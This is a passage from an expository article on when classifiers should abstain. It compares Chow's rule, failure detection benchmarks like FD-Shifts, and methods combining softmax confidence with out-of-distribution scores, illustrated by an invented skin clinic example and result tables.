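Their alternative picks one expert as a reference and estimates how often each other option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the reference fails on 20% of cases like the current one, and another option fails on 10% of cases that the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. That option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. This helps because developers know the reference's result for every labelled case, including those for which they never bought the extra information. In tests on retrieving evidence for fact-checking and on buying sensitive data about a case, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee the researchers tried. They measured those losses on the same development data they used to choose the reference, so the reported losses may be somewhat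 too low.

These methods treat each expert as a fixed function from inputs to answers. People may behave differently on deferred cases than they did in the training records, and only studies of people can measure the difference.

### When the probabilities and costs are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities and costs are right, but the abstention view includes no method for finding either. Hendrickx and colleagues note that some theoretical work, including Chow's own, takes the confidence scores as given, while in practice developers have to derive them from the predictor. The rule is therefore subject to all the problems with those scores. ASTRANet's networks misclassified the blazar with 92.7% confidence, so at c = 0.1 Chow's rule would have accepted the wrong answer. Learning to defer has this difficulty twice, because it also requires estimating how often the expert errs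 on an unfamiliar kind of case.

Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a probability estimate doesn't have to be exact, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. With c = 0.1, a network can estimate 99% when the true probability is 93% and still be right to answer. But if it estimates 92% when the true probability is 80%, it answers at an expected cost of 0.2 instead of abstaining at a cost of 0.1. Mao credits Fumera, Roli and Giacinto with a partial remedy, which is to use several thresholds instead of one when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

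Mistakes about the cost can do just as much harm. Suppose the skin clinic assumes that c is 0.4 and answers everything except the unknown disease, when c is really 0.1. Its total cost is 57 instead of 30. If it assumes that c is 0.1 and declines all 120 difficult photographs, when c is really 0.4, its total cost rises only from 63 to 66. With these figures, a clinic unsure of its costs would do better to decline too much than too little.

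Even a correct c may change as the queue grows. The first photograph in a dermatologist's queue takes a few minutes to review, but the hundredth may delay someone else's diagnosis. Chow's rule treats each input separately and can't account for the length of the queue, so a clinic with limited staff may still need to set a coverage.

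## Should a system decline likely errors or unfamiliar inputs?

Under Chow's rule, a system declines an input when its chance of error exceeds the cost of abstaining. Whether the input resembles the training data matters only as evidence of that chance. On the anomaly view, unfamiliarity is reason enough to decline. An anomaly policy would therefore decline a photograph from a new camera even if the classifier was likely to get it right, and accept an ordinary-looking mole that the classifier was likely to get wrong, while Chow's rule would accept the first and decline the second.

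### What the taxonomies sort

Researchers divide up the grounds for abstaining in several ways. The divisions partly hide this disagreement, because they sort different things.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot learn the correct relation between features and label, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple. Novelty rejection applies to inputs very different from the training examples. These may come from gaps in the training data, broken sensors, gradual change in the data, or someone trying to mislead the classifier. Despite its name, novelty rejection belongs to the anomaly view, because it depends on how much an input differs from the training examples, not on whether its class is known.

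*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* sorts research fields by their training data and tests. Anomaly detection starts from unfiltered data that may contain anomalies, while novelty detection starts from clean data of a single kind. In open-set recognition, researchers train on some classes of a dataset and test on the rest. In out-of-distribution detection, they usually train on all the classes and take the unfamiliar inputs from another dataset. The survey notes that people use the names interchangeably, although the tests differ.

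*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* sorts errors into three types. Type A errors occur on in-distribution inputs, Type B errors on inputs from unknown classes, and Type C errors on inputs that belong to a known class but look different from the training data. The paper calls the task of rejecting all three together generalized selective classification.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) takes a philosophical approach and distinguishes abstention due to ambiguity from abstention due to outliers. It also distinguishes attached systems, in which a separate rejector runs before or after the classifier, from merged systems, which learn to classify and abstain at the same time.

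| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Categories | Where it puts a new-camera photograph that the classifier gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrickx and colleagues | Reasons to reject | Ambiguity, novelty | Novelty, if it looks different enough |
| *A Unified Survey* | Research fields | Anomaly, novelty, open-set and OOD detection | Possibly an anomaly; open-set and OOD tests rarely cover it |
| *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* | Errors | Types A, B and C | Nowhere, because it is not an error |
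| Schuster | Reasons and designs | Ambiguity or outlier; attached or merged | Outlier, if it looks different enough |

The last column shows the dispute. People who start from reasons for rejection will tend to decline that photograph, but those who start from errors will want the system to classify it.

### Abstaining as suspended judgement

Philosophers say that people suspend judgement when they consider a question without settling on an answer. Schuster asks which abstaining systems come close to doing this.

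She first compares the reasons for abstaining. People may suspend judgement because the evidence favours no answer, or because they have a positive reason to suspend it, as when they know that a lottery is fair and can't say which ticket will win. She matches ambiguity with the first kind of reason, since some features of the mole suggest melanoma and others a benign mole. She matches outliers with the second, because the strangeness of the input is itself evidence for abstaining, and a filter can act on it before the classifier runs. The second match is doubtful, because her examples of the first kind include having barely any evidence, which also describes an input far from all the training data.

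Comparing designs, she favours merged systems. An attached system with a confidence threshold handles two questions: "Is this mole malignant?" and "Is that answer certain enough?" By the time it abstains, it has already picked an answer to the first, so abstaining responds only to the second. In a merged system, abstaining is one possible response to the original question, as suspended judgement is. Schuster also distinguishes two ways of training. If developers label some training images "abstain", the system learns abstention as one more correct answer. If they instead apply a small penalty for abstaining, the system resembles someone who thinks the question has an answer but can't yet tell which.

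She also argues that merged systems abstain more autonomously, because they learn the link between input and abstention instead of following a programmer's threshold. She adds that their abstentions can be explained better. In her example, Thulasidasan and colleagues randomised the labels of 10% of their training images and put a smudge on each of them. The network learned to abstain on smudged images, and heat maps showed that the smudge was the deciding feature. The only explanation available from an attached system is that its confidence was too low, though developers may be able to work out which features favoured each class.

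None of this affects how many errors a system makes. In the experiments on SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, learned scores were little better than the softmax response of the same network. A hospital may also prefer a system with less autonomy, because the hospital can change a threshold without retraining the system.

More importantly for the dispute, Schuster also observes that a system can recognise an outlier from the training inputs alone, but needs their labels too, and often the trained model, to recognise ambiguity. A pure outlier test therefore uses no information about whether the classifier would have been right.

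### Six rules for the same 1,000 photographs

The invented skin clinic shows the most each ground for declining can achieve. Suppose each group of photographs has a perfect detector, and declining counts as 0.35 of an error.

| Rule | Declined | Right answers lost | Errors left | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 | 75 in 1,000 | 7.5% | 75 |
| Decline the ambiguous images | 70 | 42 | 47 in 930 | 5.1% | 71.5 |
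| Decline the unfamiliar images (new camera and unknown disease) | 50 | 21 | 46 in 950 | 4.8% | 63.5 |
| Decline only the unknown disease | 20 | 0 | 55 in 980 | 5.6% | 62 |
| Decline all three groups | 120 | 63 | 18 in 880 | 2.0% | 60 |
| Decline the ambiguous images and the unknown disease | 90 | 42 | 27 in 910 | 3.0% | 58.5 |

Declining on any single ground leaves an error rate of at least 4.8%. Declining only images of the unknown disease leaves more errors than declining only the ambiguous images or only the unfamiliar ones, but its cost is lower because it withholds no correct answers.

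The policy with the lowest total cost answers the photographs from the new camera, because answering all 30 produces nine errors, while declining them has a cost equal to 10.5 errors. It declines the ambiguous images, although they look normal, because the classifier is wrong about 40% of them. This policy is the best of the six whenever the cost of declining an image is between 0.3 and 0.4 errors. Below 0.3, the clinic should decline all three groups, and above 0.4, it should decline only the images of the unknown disease.

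A defender of the anomaly view can object that the clinic doesn't know the error rate on the new camera until someone has labelled photographs from it. If the true rate is 50% instead of 30%, the policy with the lowest estimated cost actually costs 64.5, while declining all three groups still costs 60. That is a good reason to decline unfamiliar inputs until a dermatologist has checked enough of them to estimate the rate.

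### The case against the "outlier" label

Jaeger and colleagues applied this argument to how researchers test their methods. Papers on OOD detection usually state that their purpose is to prevent a classifier's failures, but then measure how well a score separates one dataset from another. In the skin clinic, a score that placed all 50 unfamiliar photographs below the other 950 would get a perfect AUROC of 1 on such a test. If the classifier abstained on those 50, it would still make 46 of its 75 errors and would withhold 21 correct answers.

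The label "outlier" is also vague, because nobody can say exactly how different the lighting, the camera or the breed of animal must be before an image stops being normal. It is much clearer whether a classifier's answer was wrong. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label when there is no classifier, as in much anomaly detection on unlabelled data. When there is one, they want abstention to be judged by the classifier's errors instead.

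Jaeger and colleagues also criticise research on misclassification for testing mostly on data from the same source as the training set, and for usually measuring performance with AUROC, which does not account for a method's effect on the classifier's accuracy. ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict the probability of the true class, had beaten Monte Carlo dropout on AUROC, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On AURC, which reflects both error detection and accuracy, dropout did better, scoring 0.0670 against ConfidNet's 0.0727 on CIFAR-100 (lower is better). Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC for every method that aims to detect failures.

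Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, applies it to six image datasets: wildlife-camera pictures, biomedical images, house numbers and three collections of everyday photographs. They trained convolutional networks, the older standard for images, and a newer design, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The scores came from all the competing fields and included the softmax response, the largest logit, entropy, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout, Deep Gamblers and the Mahalanobis distance.

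The researchers then tested each classifier on up to four kinds of change. Sub-class shift introduces unfamiliar members of known classes. For CIFAR-100, they merged the hundred classes into broader ones and left one original class out of each during training. Corruption shift applies 15 kinds of image damage at five intensities. The other two kinds are new classes that fit the task, such as an unknown animal among animals, and new classes from a different context, such as house numbers. In the new-class tests, the researchers removed the classifier's mistakes on known classes so that the result would reflect only how well a score handled new classes.

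These are some of the results for the vision transformer, as AURC times 1,000. Lower is better.

| Training set | Test | Softmax response | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sub-class shift | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
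| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| Wildlife cameras | Ordinary images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| Wildlife cameras | Sub-class shift | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| Wildlife cameras | Held-out classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| House numbers | Held-out digits | 147 | 146 | 124 |

The softmax response was clearly better on ordinary images and under both kinds of covariate shift. Under sub-class shift on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance had more than twice the AURC of the softmax response. This is probably because an unfamiliar member of a known class lies far from the training images even when the classifier labels it correctly, so abstaining based on distance rejects many correct answers.

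Mahalanobis distance did better on some new classes, as its supporters would predict. But it did worse on house numbers with the CIFAR-100 classifier, and much worse on the held-out wildlife classes. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that features learned on ImageNet don't suit wildlife-camera pictures well, since the transformer also did worse than the convolutional network on that set.

In the benchmark, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures, though there were exceptions on single datasets. The baselines included the softmax response averaged over Monte Carlo dropout. The results also did not support the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Expected entropy, which should capture aleatoric uncertainty, did better than mutual information on ordinary images, as the theory predicts. But mutual information, which should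 capture epistemic uncertainty, showed no advantage under distribution shift. For the convolutional network on the held-out wildlife classes, its AURC was 0.218, worse than the 0.175 for expected entropy.

The softmax response did this well partly because Jaeger and colleagues stored it with 64 bits. The usual 32 bits round values very close to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, logit gaps of 18 and 25 then both give a softmax response of 1, so the system can't rank the two inputs. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, such rounding errors occurred in 82% of cases and lowered the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.949 to 0.859. In earlier papers that used 32 bits, new methods may have beaten a softmax response weakened by rounding.

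### What later work kept and what it changed

The ranking of scores in FD-Shifts (2022) is out of date, but later papers still use its account of what failure detection should achieve. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) adopts it as the "new" setting for failure detection, in which a system should accept correct predictions under covariate shift and reject every failure, including inputs from new classes. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) applies FD-Shifts' requirements and AURC to segmentation, where a network outlines organs or tumours instead of choosing one label.

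Because confident errors dominate AURC, Traub and colleagues re-ranked the scores on FD-Shifts with AUGRC, which divides the errors by all inputs instead of only the answered ones. With five predictions, an error in the most confident one weighs five times as much as an error in the least confident one under AUGRC, compared with about eleven times under AURC.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* agrees that OOD scores work poorly for deciding when to abstain, but disputes that the softmax response works best. It proposes the confidence margin, the gap between the two largest logits. Unlike the softmax response, the margin ranks inputs in the same order at every temperature.

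The researchers tested the scores on a strong ImageNet classifier called EVA, without retraining it. The test images were the 50,000 ordinary ones, 950,000 corrupted ones and 17,256 photographs of classes not on ImageNet's list. The results are again AURC times 1,000.

| Test images | Margin | Softmax response | Nearest neighbours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 69.0 |
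| Ordinary and corrupted | 47.7 | 59.3 | 67.8 | 111 |
| Ordinary and new classes | 117 | 126 | 108 | 181 |
| All three | 54.3 | 65.6 | 71.6 | 118 |

The margin's advantage over the softmax response was greatest when the system answered only a small share of inputs. On all three kinds of image combined, the average error rate at coverages up to 10% was 0.34% with the margin and 5.2% with the softmax response. The two performed about equally on wildlife pictures and Amazon reviews, though the softmax response was slightly better on the wildlife pictures at low coverage.

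The nearest-neighbour score, which measures distance to training examples, ranked first when the researchers added only images from new classes, which made up 26% of that test. In the test with all three kinds of input, new classes made up less than 2% of the images, and the score ranked below both the margin and the softmax response. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how many inputs of each kind researchers choose to include in a test.

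Trained methods have also continued to appear. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports beating all its baselines on combinations of video, sound and motion, with a better AURC under most of the video corruptions tested. It also reports higher classification accuracy on every dataset, so part of the gain may come from a better classifier, as with earlier integrated methods.

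### Ultrasound scanners and fetal anatomy

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested the conflict directly, using a classifier that sorts fetal ultrasound images by the body part they show (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax). OOD detectors normally use the uncertainty of the classifier they protect. The researchers asked whether a network trained for another task would give a better warning. They trained networks on the same 8,963 images for four tasks, which were to recognise the body part, the scanner, the image type or the mother's body-mass group. Each task was combined with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and repeated five times, making 160 models in total.

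The first task was to detect images from two other sources, a site with similar equipment and African clinics with less advanced scanners. The anatomy classifiers lost some accuracy on the first set and more on the second. With almost every uncertainty measure, the networks trained to recognise scanners were best at separating both sets from the original images. Scanner recognition depends on texture and noise, which change with the equipment.

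The anatomy networks, however, were much better than the scanner networks at detecting images from the original site that showed other body parts. The scanner networks were slightly better on the equivalent images from the second site, perhaps because some of those images came from different probes.

Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide when the anatomy classifier should abstain. Uncertainty from the anatomy networks generally gave higher accuracy across levels of coverage, on both sets of images from elsewhere, although the researchers had expected the best detectors of shifted images to do best here too. A grainy picture of a femur can still be easy to recognise, so declining it for its graininess loses a correct answer.

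The study is good evidence that a method can do well at detecting shift or at abstaining without doing well at both, but its design favours the error-based view in two ways. The abstention test used only images of the four known body parts, where declining outliers is most likely to discard correct answers. On images of other body parts, every answer would have been wrong, and a good outlier detector might have done better. The scanner networks were also not trained on anatomy, so their uncertainty could only indirectly reflect the anatomy classifier's mistakes. Comparing outlier and error scores from the same anatomy network would be fairer to the anomaly view.

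### When the outlier is what matters

Some users need to know about unfamiliar inputs even when the classifier gets them right. Wong and colleagues distinguish monitoring from referral in a hospital. A monitoring system should report when incoming images have changed enough to justify retraining, so it should use the best detector of shift. A referral system passes uncertain cases to clinicians, so it should use the score that works best for abstention. Schuster gives a similar use for outliers. If a dog classifier was trained only on summer photographs, its developers can learn from a photograph of a dog in the snow which pictures to add. For ASTRANet, which classifies short-lived events in the sky, a rare object may be the most valuable thing in the data.

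Even generalized selective classification leaves a place for outlier detection. The paper that proposed it assumes that an earlier step has already removed inputs that follow no statistical pattern, such as those a broken sensor may produce. That step is the kind of filter that proponents of the anomaly view recommend.

These uses call for flagging an input, which a system can do without declining it. The skin clinic can answer the 30 photographs from the new camera and send a technician one message saying that a new camera is in use. Declining them would cost 10.5 and might give the technician no more information. The reply justifies a separate alarm for outliers, but it doesn't show that the system should withhold its answers.

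Unfamiliarity should also count towards declining if tests show that the classifier is wrong more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones with the same confidence score. Suppose that at 92% confidence the clinic's classifier is wrong on 8% of familiar photographs and 25% of unfamiliar ones, and that a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining. The clinic should then answer the familiar ones and decline the rest, perhaps using a score that combines confidence and familiarity. If the classifier is wrong on 8% of both, the clinic should answer the unfamiliar ones too, because declining them would mostly lose right answers.

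To find out which inputs a system should decline, researchers would have to keep one classifier fixed and collect every input it received in real use over several months. They would need correct labels for all of them, including those the system would have declined, and agreed costs for errors and abstentions. FD-Shifts reports each kind of shift separately and doesn't estimate how often each occurs in practice. The ImageNet tests used 19 corrupted images for every ordinary one. Until someone measures the mixture a particular system receives, its developers should probably rank inputs by a well-computed softmax response or margin and report outliers separately. They should decline unfamiliar inputs as a group only while the error rate on them is unknown or exceeds the cost of abstaining.

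## Can one score detect both kinds of failure?

A developer who ranks inputs by softmax response still has to deal with confident answers on inputs from unknown classes. The simplest solution would be a single score, computed from the classifier itself, that is low for both likely errors and unknown classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that developers can't rely on any such score, because training on known classes doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes other classes.

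For example, a network trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features the network uses to separate them. The network's logits reflect how hard it is to choose between car and truck, and its features reflect how closely the input resembles the training images in ways that matter for that choice, but neither measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

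### What the features and logits miss

Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance.

Li and colleagues tested how much of this failure any feature-based score would share. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ordinary and OOD images. A real detector would not have this training data. The oracle still made mistakes on held-out images, especially with ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes chosen to be difficult. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on that set was more than 5 points short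 of perfect. The features probably do lack some of the necessary information, but "irreducible", the paper's term for this error, is too strong because a linear oracle can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch.

The features contain some of the information needed to detect outliers, but it is hard to use. Computing the Mahalanobis distance in only the most useful directions of feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the researchers found those directions using the OOD images themselves, and the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. Developers would therefore have to know the outliers before choosing the directions.

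Scores based on logits fail in two ways. They are low for many ordinary images, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label, and they separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They are also high for many OOD images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that kept 95% of ordinary images also kept more than 60% of OOD images on average. At that rate, the invented skin clinic would decline 49 photographs of known conditions and still answer about 12 of the 20 photographs of the unknown disease.

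One of their results counts as a failure only on the anomaly view. They took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs from another collection, SNLI. More than 95% of the pairs passed the threshold, so the scores were no better than chance at distinguishing them from pairs in the original collection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the classifier may well have answered many of those pairs correctly.

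### Why the usual repairs fall short

Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and by more than 10% on images of known classes that looked different from the training data. Diers and Pigorsch had found almost no loss, but they measured only the original task. In the skin clinic, this loss of accuracy could remove some of the 21 right answers on photographs from the new camera.

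Another fix is to add a class called "other" and train the network on examples of it. The researchers tried this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network then put bottles and cans in the new class, but didn't reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. An "other" class thus works for outliers that resemble its examples, but the developers of a self-driving car, for instance, can't list everything that might appear on a road.

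Epistemic uncertainty seems better suited to the task because it should be high wherever the network has seen too little data, but it can fade even on unfamiliar inputs as training data accumulate. Fewer settings of the weights remain plausible, and those that remain agree with each other on strange inputs as well as familiar ones. With unlimited data, a network with a fixed number of weights would have almost no epistemic uncertainty, even about inputs unlike its training data. Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks with a Bayesian last layer. As they added training data, the classifier got worse at detecting OOD images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

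The argument doesn't apply to every Bayesian method. The component that Kristiadi and colleagues added should not fade in this way, but its guarantee holds only at extreme distances.

### Counting both failures together

Part of this criticism matters less to a system that abstains. Declining a photograph of several objects is a mistake if the aim is to find foreign images, but it may be right if the classifier was likely to mislabel the photograph. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, built this into a task they call SCOD, in which the system receives inputs from both known and unknown classes. A right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer on a known class carries a penalty of β, and any answer on an unknown class carries a penalty of 1 − β. The aim is to minimise the average penalty over the answers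 given. The score has to separate right answers from both kinds of failure, but it doesn't have to distinguish between the two kinds.

A better OOD detector can be worse at detecting both kinds of failure together. Xia and Bouganis compared the energy score with the softmax response on a network that recognises 200 ImageNet classes, using nature photographs as outliers. Energy was better at separating known from unknown classes because it gave misclassified images of known classes scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It was no better at separating outliers from correctly classified images, and worse at separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones, so a system using it would make more errors at the same coverage.

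### The best single score

A single number could rank both kinds of failure correctly, but the softmax response can't, because the classifier divides all the probability among the classes it knows. The table shows the effect for three photographs, assuming the true probabilities are known.

| Photograph | Melanoma | Benign mole | New disease | Ideal softmax response | Chance that "benign" is right |
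|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The system should decline B first, but the softmax response gives A and B the same score and C the lowest, so the system declines C first. Calibrating the classifier on the known classes would not help, because it has made no mistake about them. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that thresholding the softmax response can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions for this reason.

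The missing information is how common such an input is among outliers compared with ordinary data. Let r(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong if x belongs to a known class, which is 1 minus the ideal softmax response. Let g(x) be the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), and let ρ be the number of outliers per ordinary input. Then

chance of being right = (1 − r(x)) / (1 + ρ g(x))

With this formula and a cost c of abstaining, Chow's rule becomes

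decline if r(x) + ρ(1 − c) g(x) > c

The skin clinic receives 20 photographs of the unknown disease for every 980 others, so ρ is about 0.02. If c is 0.1, the ratio g has a weight of about 0.018. If an ideal classifier is 95% sure of a photograph, the system should decline it when such photographs are more than 2.7 times as common among cases of the unknown disease as among known conditions. If the classifier is 99% sure, the system should decline the photograph when they are more than 4.9 times as common.

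Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that the best rule keeps this form under other goals too. The system declines when

r(x) + w g(x) > λ

and only the weight w and the threshold λ change. With w = 0 this is the ordinary Chow's rule. If only the outliers matter, the rule depends on g alone.

In the version by Franc and colleagues, the system must answer at least a share t of the inputs from known classes. Subject to that, it minimises (1 − α) times the error rate on those answers plus α times the share of outliers it answers. The weight is then

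w = αt / (1 − α)

With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, w is 0.9, about fifty times the weight in the clinic example. It is larger because this goal counts the share of outliers answered, however rare outliers are. Developers can apply the formula without knowing how common outliers will be, but they need some idea to choose a sensible α. The clinic would need an α of about 0.02.

### SIRC and the plug-in estimators

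Xia and Bouganis proposed a combined score before this theory existed. Their method, SIRC, starts from the softmax response s₁ and lowers the score when a second number, s₂, suggests that the input is unfamiliar. One choice for s₂ is the sum of the absolute values of the network's features, which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images. The combined score is

C = −(1 − s₁)(1 + exp(−b(s₂ − a)))

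where b is one divided by the standard deviation of s₂ on ordinary data, and a is three standard deviations below its mean. For an input with an average s₂, the second factor is 1.05 and hardly matters. If s₂ is three standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 2, and an input with a softmax response of 0.90 ranks about level with an ordinary-looking one at 0.81.

The multiplication largely preserves the ranking of ordinary inputs, but it also makes the system unlikely to decline the most confident errors. An input with a softmax response of exactly 1 has a C of zero whatever s₂ is, so the system would decline it last. An input at 0.999 would rank below an ordinary-looking one at 0.90 only if its s₂ were more than 7.6 standard deviations below the mean. The optimal rule adds the two terms, so a large enough density ratio is sufficient for declining an input even when the classifier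 is certain.

Narasimhan and colleagues follow the optimal rule more directly. Their black-box estimator puts an existing confidence score and an existing OOD score into the formula, treating the OOD score as a true density ratio. Nothing guarantees that it is one, so the results vary. These are some of their results for an ImageNet classifier when half of the test images are OOD. Each figure is the area under a risk-coverage curve that weights an answered outlier three times as heavily as an ordinary error, so lower is better. The residual score measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training features.

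| Outliers | Softmax response | SIRC, feature sum | Plug-in, feature sum | Plug-in, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.191 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

The plug-in estimator beat the softmax response on five of the eight sets of outliers when it used the residual score, but lost on all eight when it used the feature sum. SIRC with the feature sum stayed within 0.012 of the softmax response, so multiplying the scores limited both the harm from a poor second score and the possible gain. On CIFAR-100, which plug-in version did better depended on the outliers. The residual version was better on house numbers, at 0.204 against 0.223, and much worse on textures, at 0.461 against 0.241. A developer who doesn't know what the outliers will look like therefore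 can't tell which version to use.

### Learning about outliers from deployment

More training data cannot show which score to prefer, because the answer depends on where the outliers lie. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary data are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the outliers follow one of the same width centred on 2. A suspicion score based on the true density of the ordinary data rises with distance from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A score that rises with the number itself does better, at 0.92, although it describes the ordinary data very badly. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the second score's AUROC would fall to 0.08, even though the ordinary data would be unchanged.

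Franc and colleagues prove a general version of this: SCOD is not PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") from in-distribution data alone if the algorithm can choose between at least two different ways of selecting inputs. A problem is PAC-learnable if an algorithm with enough examples can get as close as desired to the best possible result, with a probability as high as desired, whatever the distributions involved.

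The proof allows success under assumptions about the outliers. For example, density methods give the right ratio if outliers are spread evenly over the space of inputs, since g is then proportional to 1/p_in. But outliers spread evenly on a linear scale are not spread evenly on a logarithmic one, so whether this assumption holds depends on how developers measure the inputs.

Developers can replace such assumptions with data. Franc and colleagues propose POSCOD, which needs only a collection of unlabelled inputs from real use, with ordinary cases and outliers mixed together. Developers train a second classifier to tell this mixture from the original training inputs. If the two collections are the same size and a share π of the mixture consists of outliers, the ideal odds that an input x came from the mixture are

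odds(x) = π g(x) + (1 − π)

POSCOD estimates both the odds and π, then solves for g. An input type that is 50 times as common among outliers has odds of 25.5 if outliers make up half of the mixture, but only 1.98 if they make up 2%, as in the skin clinic. The signal is much weaker in the clinic, so POSCOD would need many more photographs to estimate g well.

Franc and colleagues tested the method on an ImageNet classifier with mixtures that were half outliers. The figures show their combined risk (α = 0.5) in percent, averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The outliers in the first two columns are new classes that are hard to tell from ImageNet's.

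| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Nature | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| SIRC with an existing OOD score | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Learned ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC with the learned ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Softmax response and learned ratio, added | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

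Neither component does well alone, but adding the two together cuts the risk by about 40% to 65% compared with the softmax response. The second classifier used the original network's features, so those features contained a good deal of information about even the difficult outliers. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that much of the error comes from not knowing which features matter.

This is the best evidence for a single combined score, but it comes from favourable conditions. The outliers in the mixture and in the test were different images from the same dataset, so the second classifier may partly have learned to recognise that dataset. Franc and colleagues report that the advantage persists across a wide range of outlier shares, but they did not show that it persists when the outliers change.

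Narasimhan and colleagues did test that, using a similar method that also learns from a mixture. They trained it with one collection of outliers and tested it on five others, then repeated this with a second training collection. In seven of the ten comparisons, one of the black-box estimators, which had seen no outliers, did better. When the training and test outliers came from the same dataset, the learned method beat both black-box estimators on five of seven datasets, although outliers made up only 10% of its mixture. Knowing which kind of outlier to expect therefore seems to matter more than having many examples.

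### Two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose keeping the two scores separate, so that the system answers only if an OOD score exceeds one threshold and the softmax response exceeds another. They evaluate this rule with DS-AURC, a version of AURC for two scores. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage of the known classes, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk at each coverage. The table gives DS-AURC times 1,000 for the softmax response alone and for the softmax response paired with the best second score for each test. "Near" outliers resemble the known classes, and "far" ones do not.

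| Network and known classes | Outliers | Softmax response | With the best second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 202.4 | 196.5 | 3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 367.6 | 313.1 | 15% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far | 98.1 | 77.3 | 21% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Near | 168.3 | 146.4 | 13% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Far | 48.1 | 39.3 | 18% |

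The researchers conclude that a second score helps a lot with far outliers but only slightly with near ones. That describes the first two networks well, but DINOv3, the strongest of the three, gained 13% on near outliers, so better features may narrow the gap.

These reductions overstate what a deployed system would gain. Someone choosing both thresholds on the evaluation data can always set one so low that it excludes nothing, which leaves the single-score system, so two scores can't do worse than one on this measure, as the paper proves. Even a second score made of random numbers would usually seem to help a little, because some pairs of thresholds would exclude a few extra errors by luck. The table also shows the best of many second scores, which is another choice made in hindsight.

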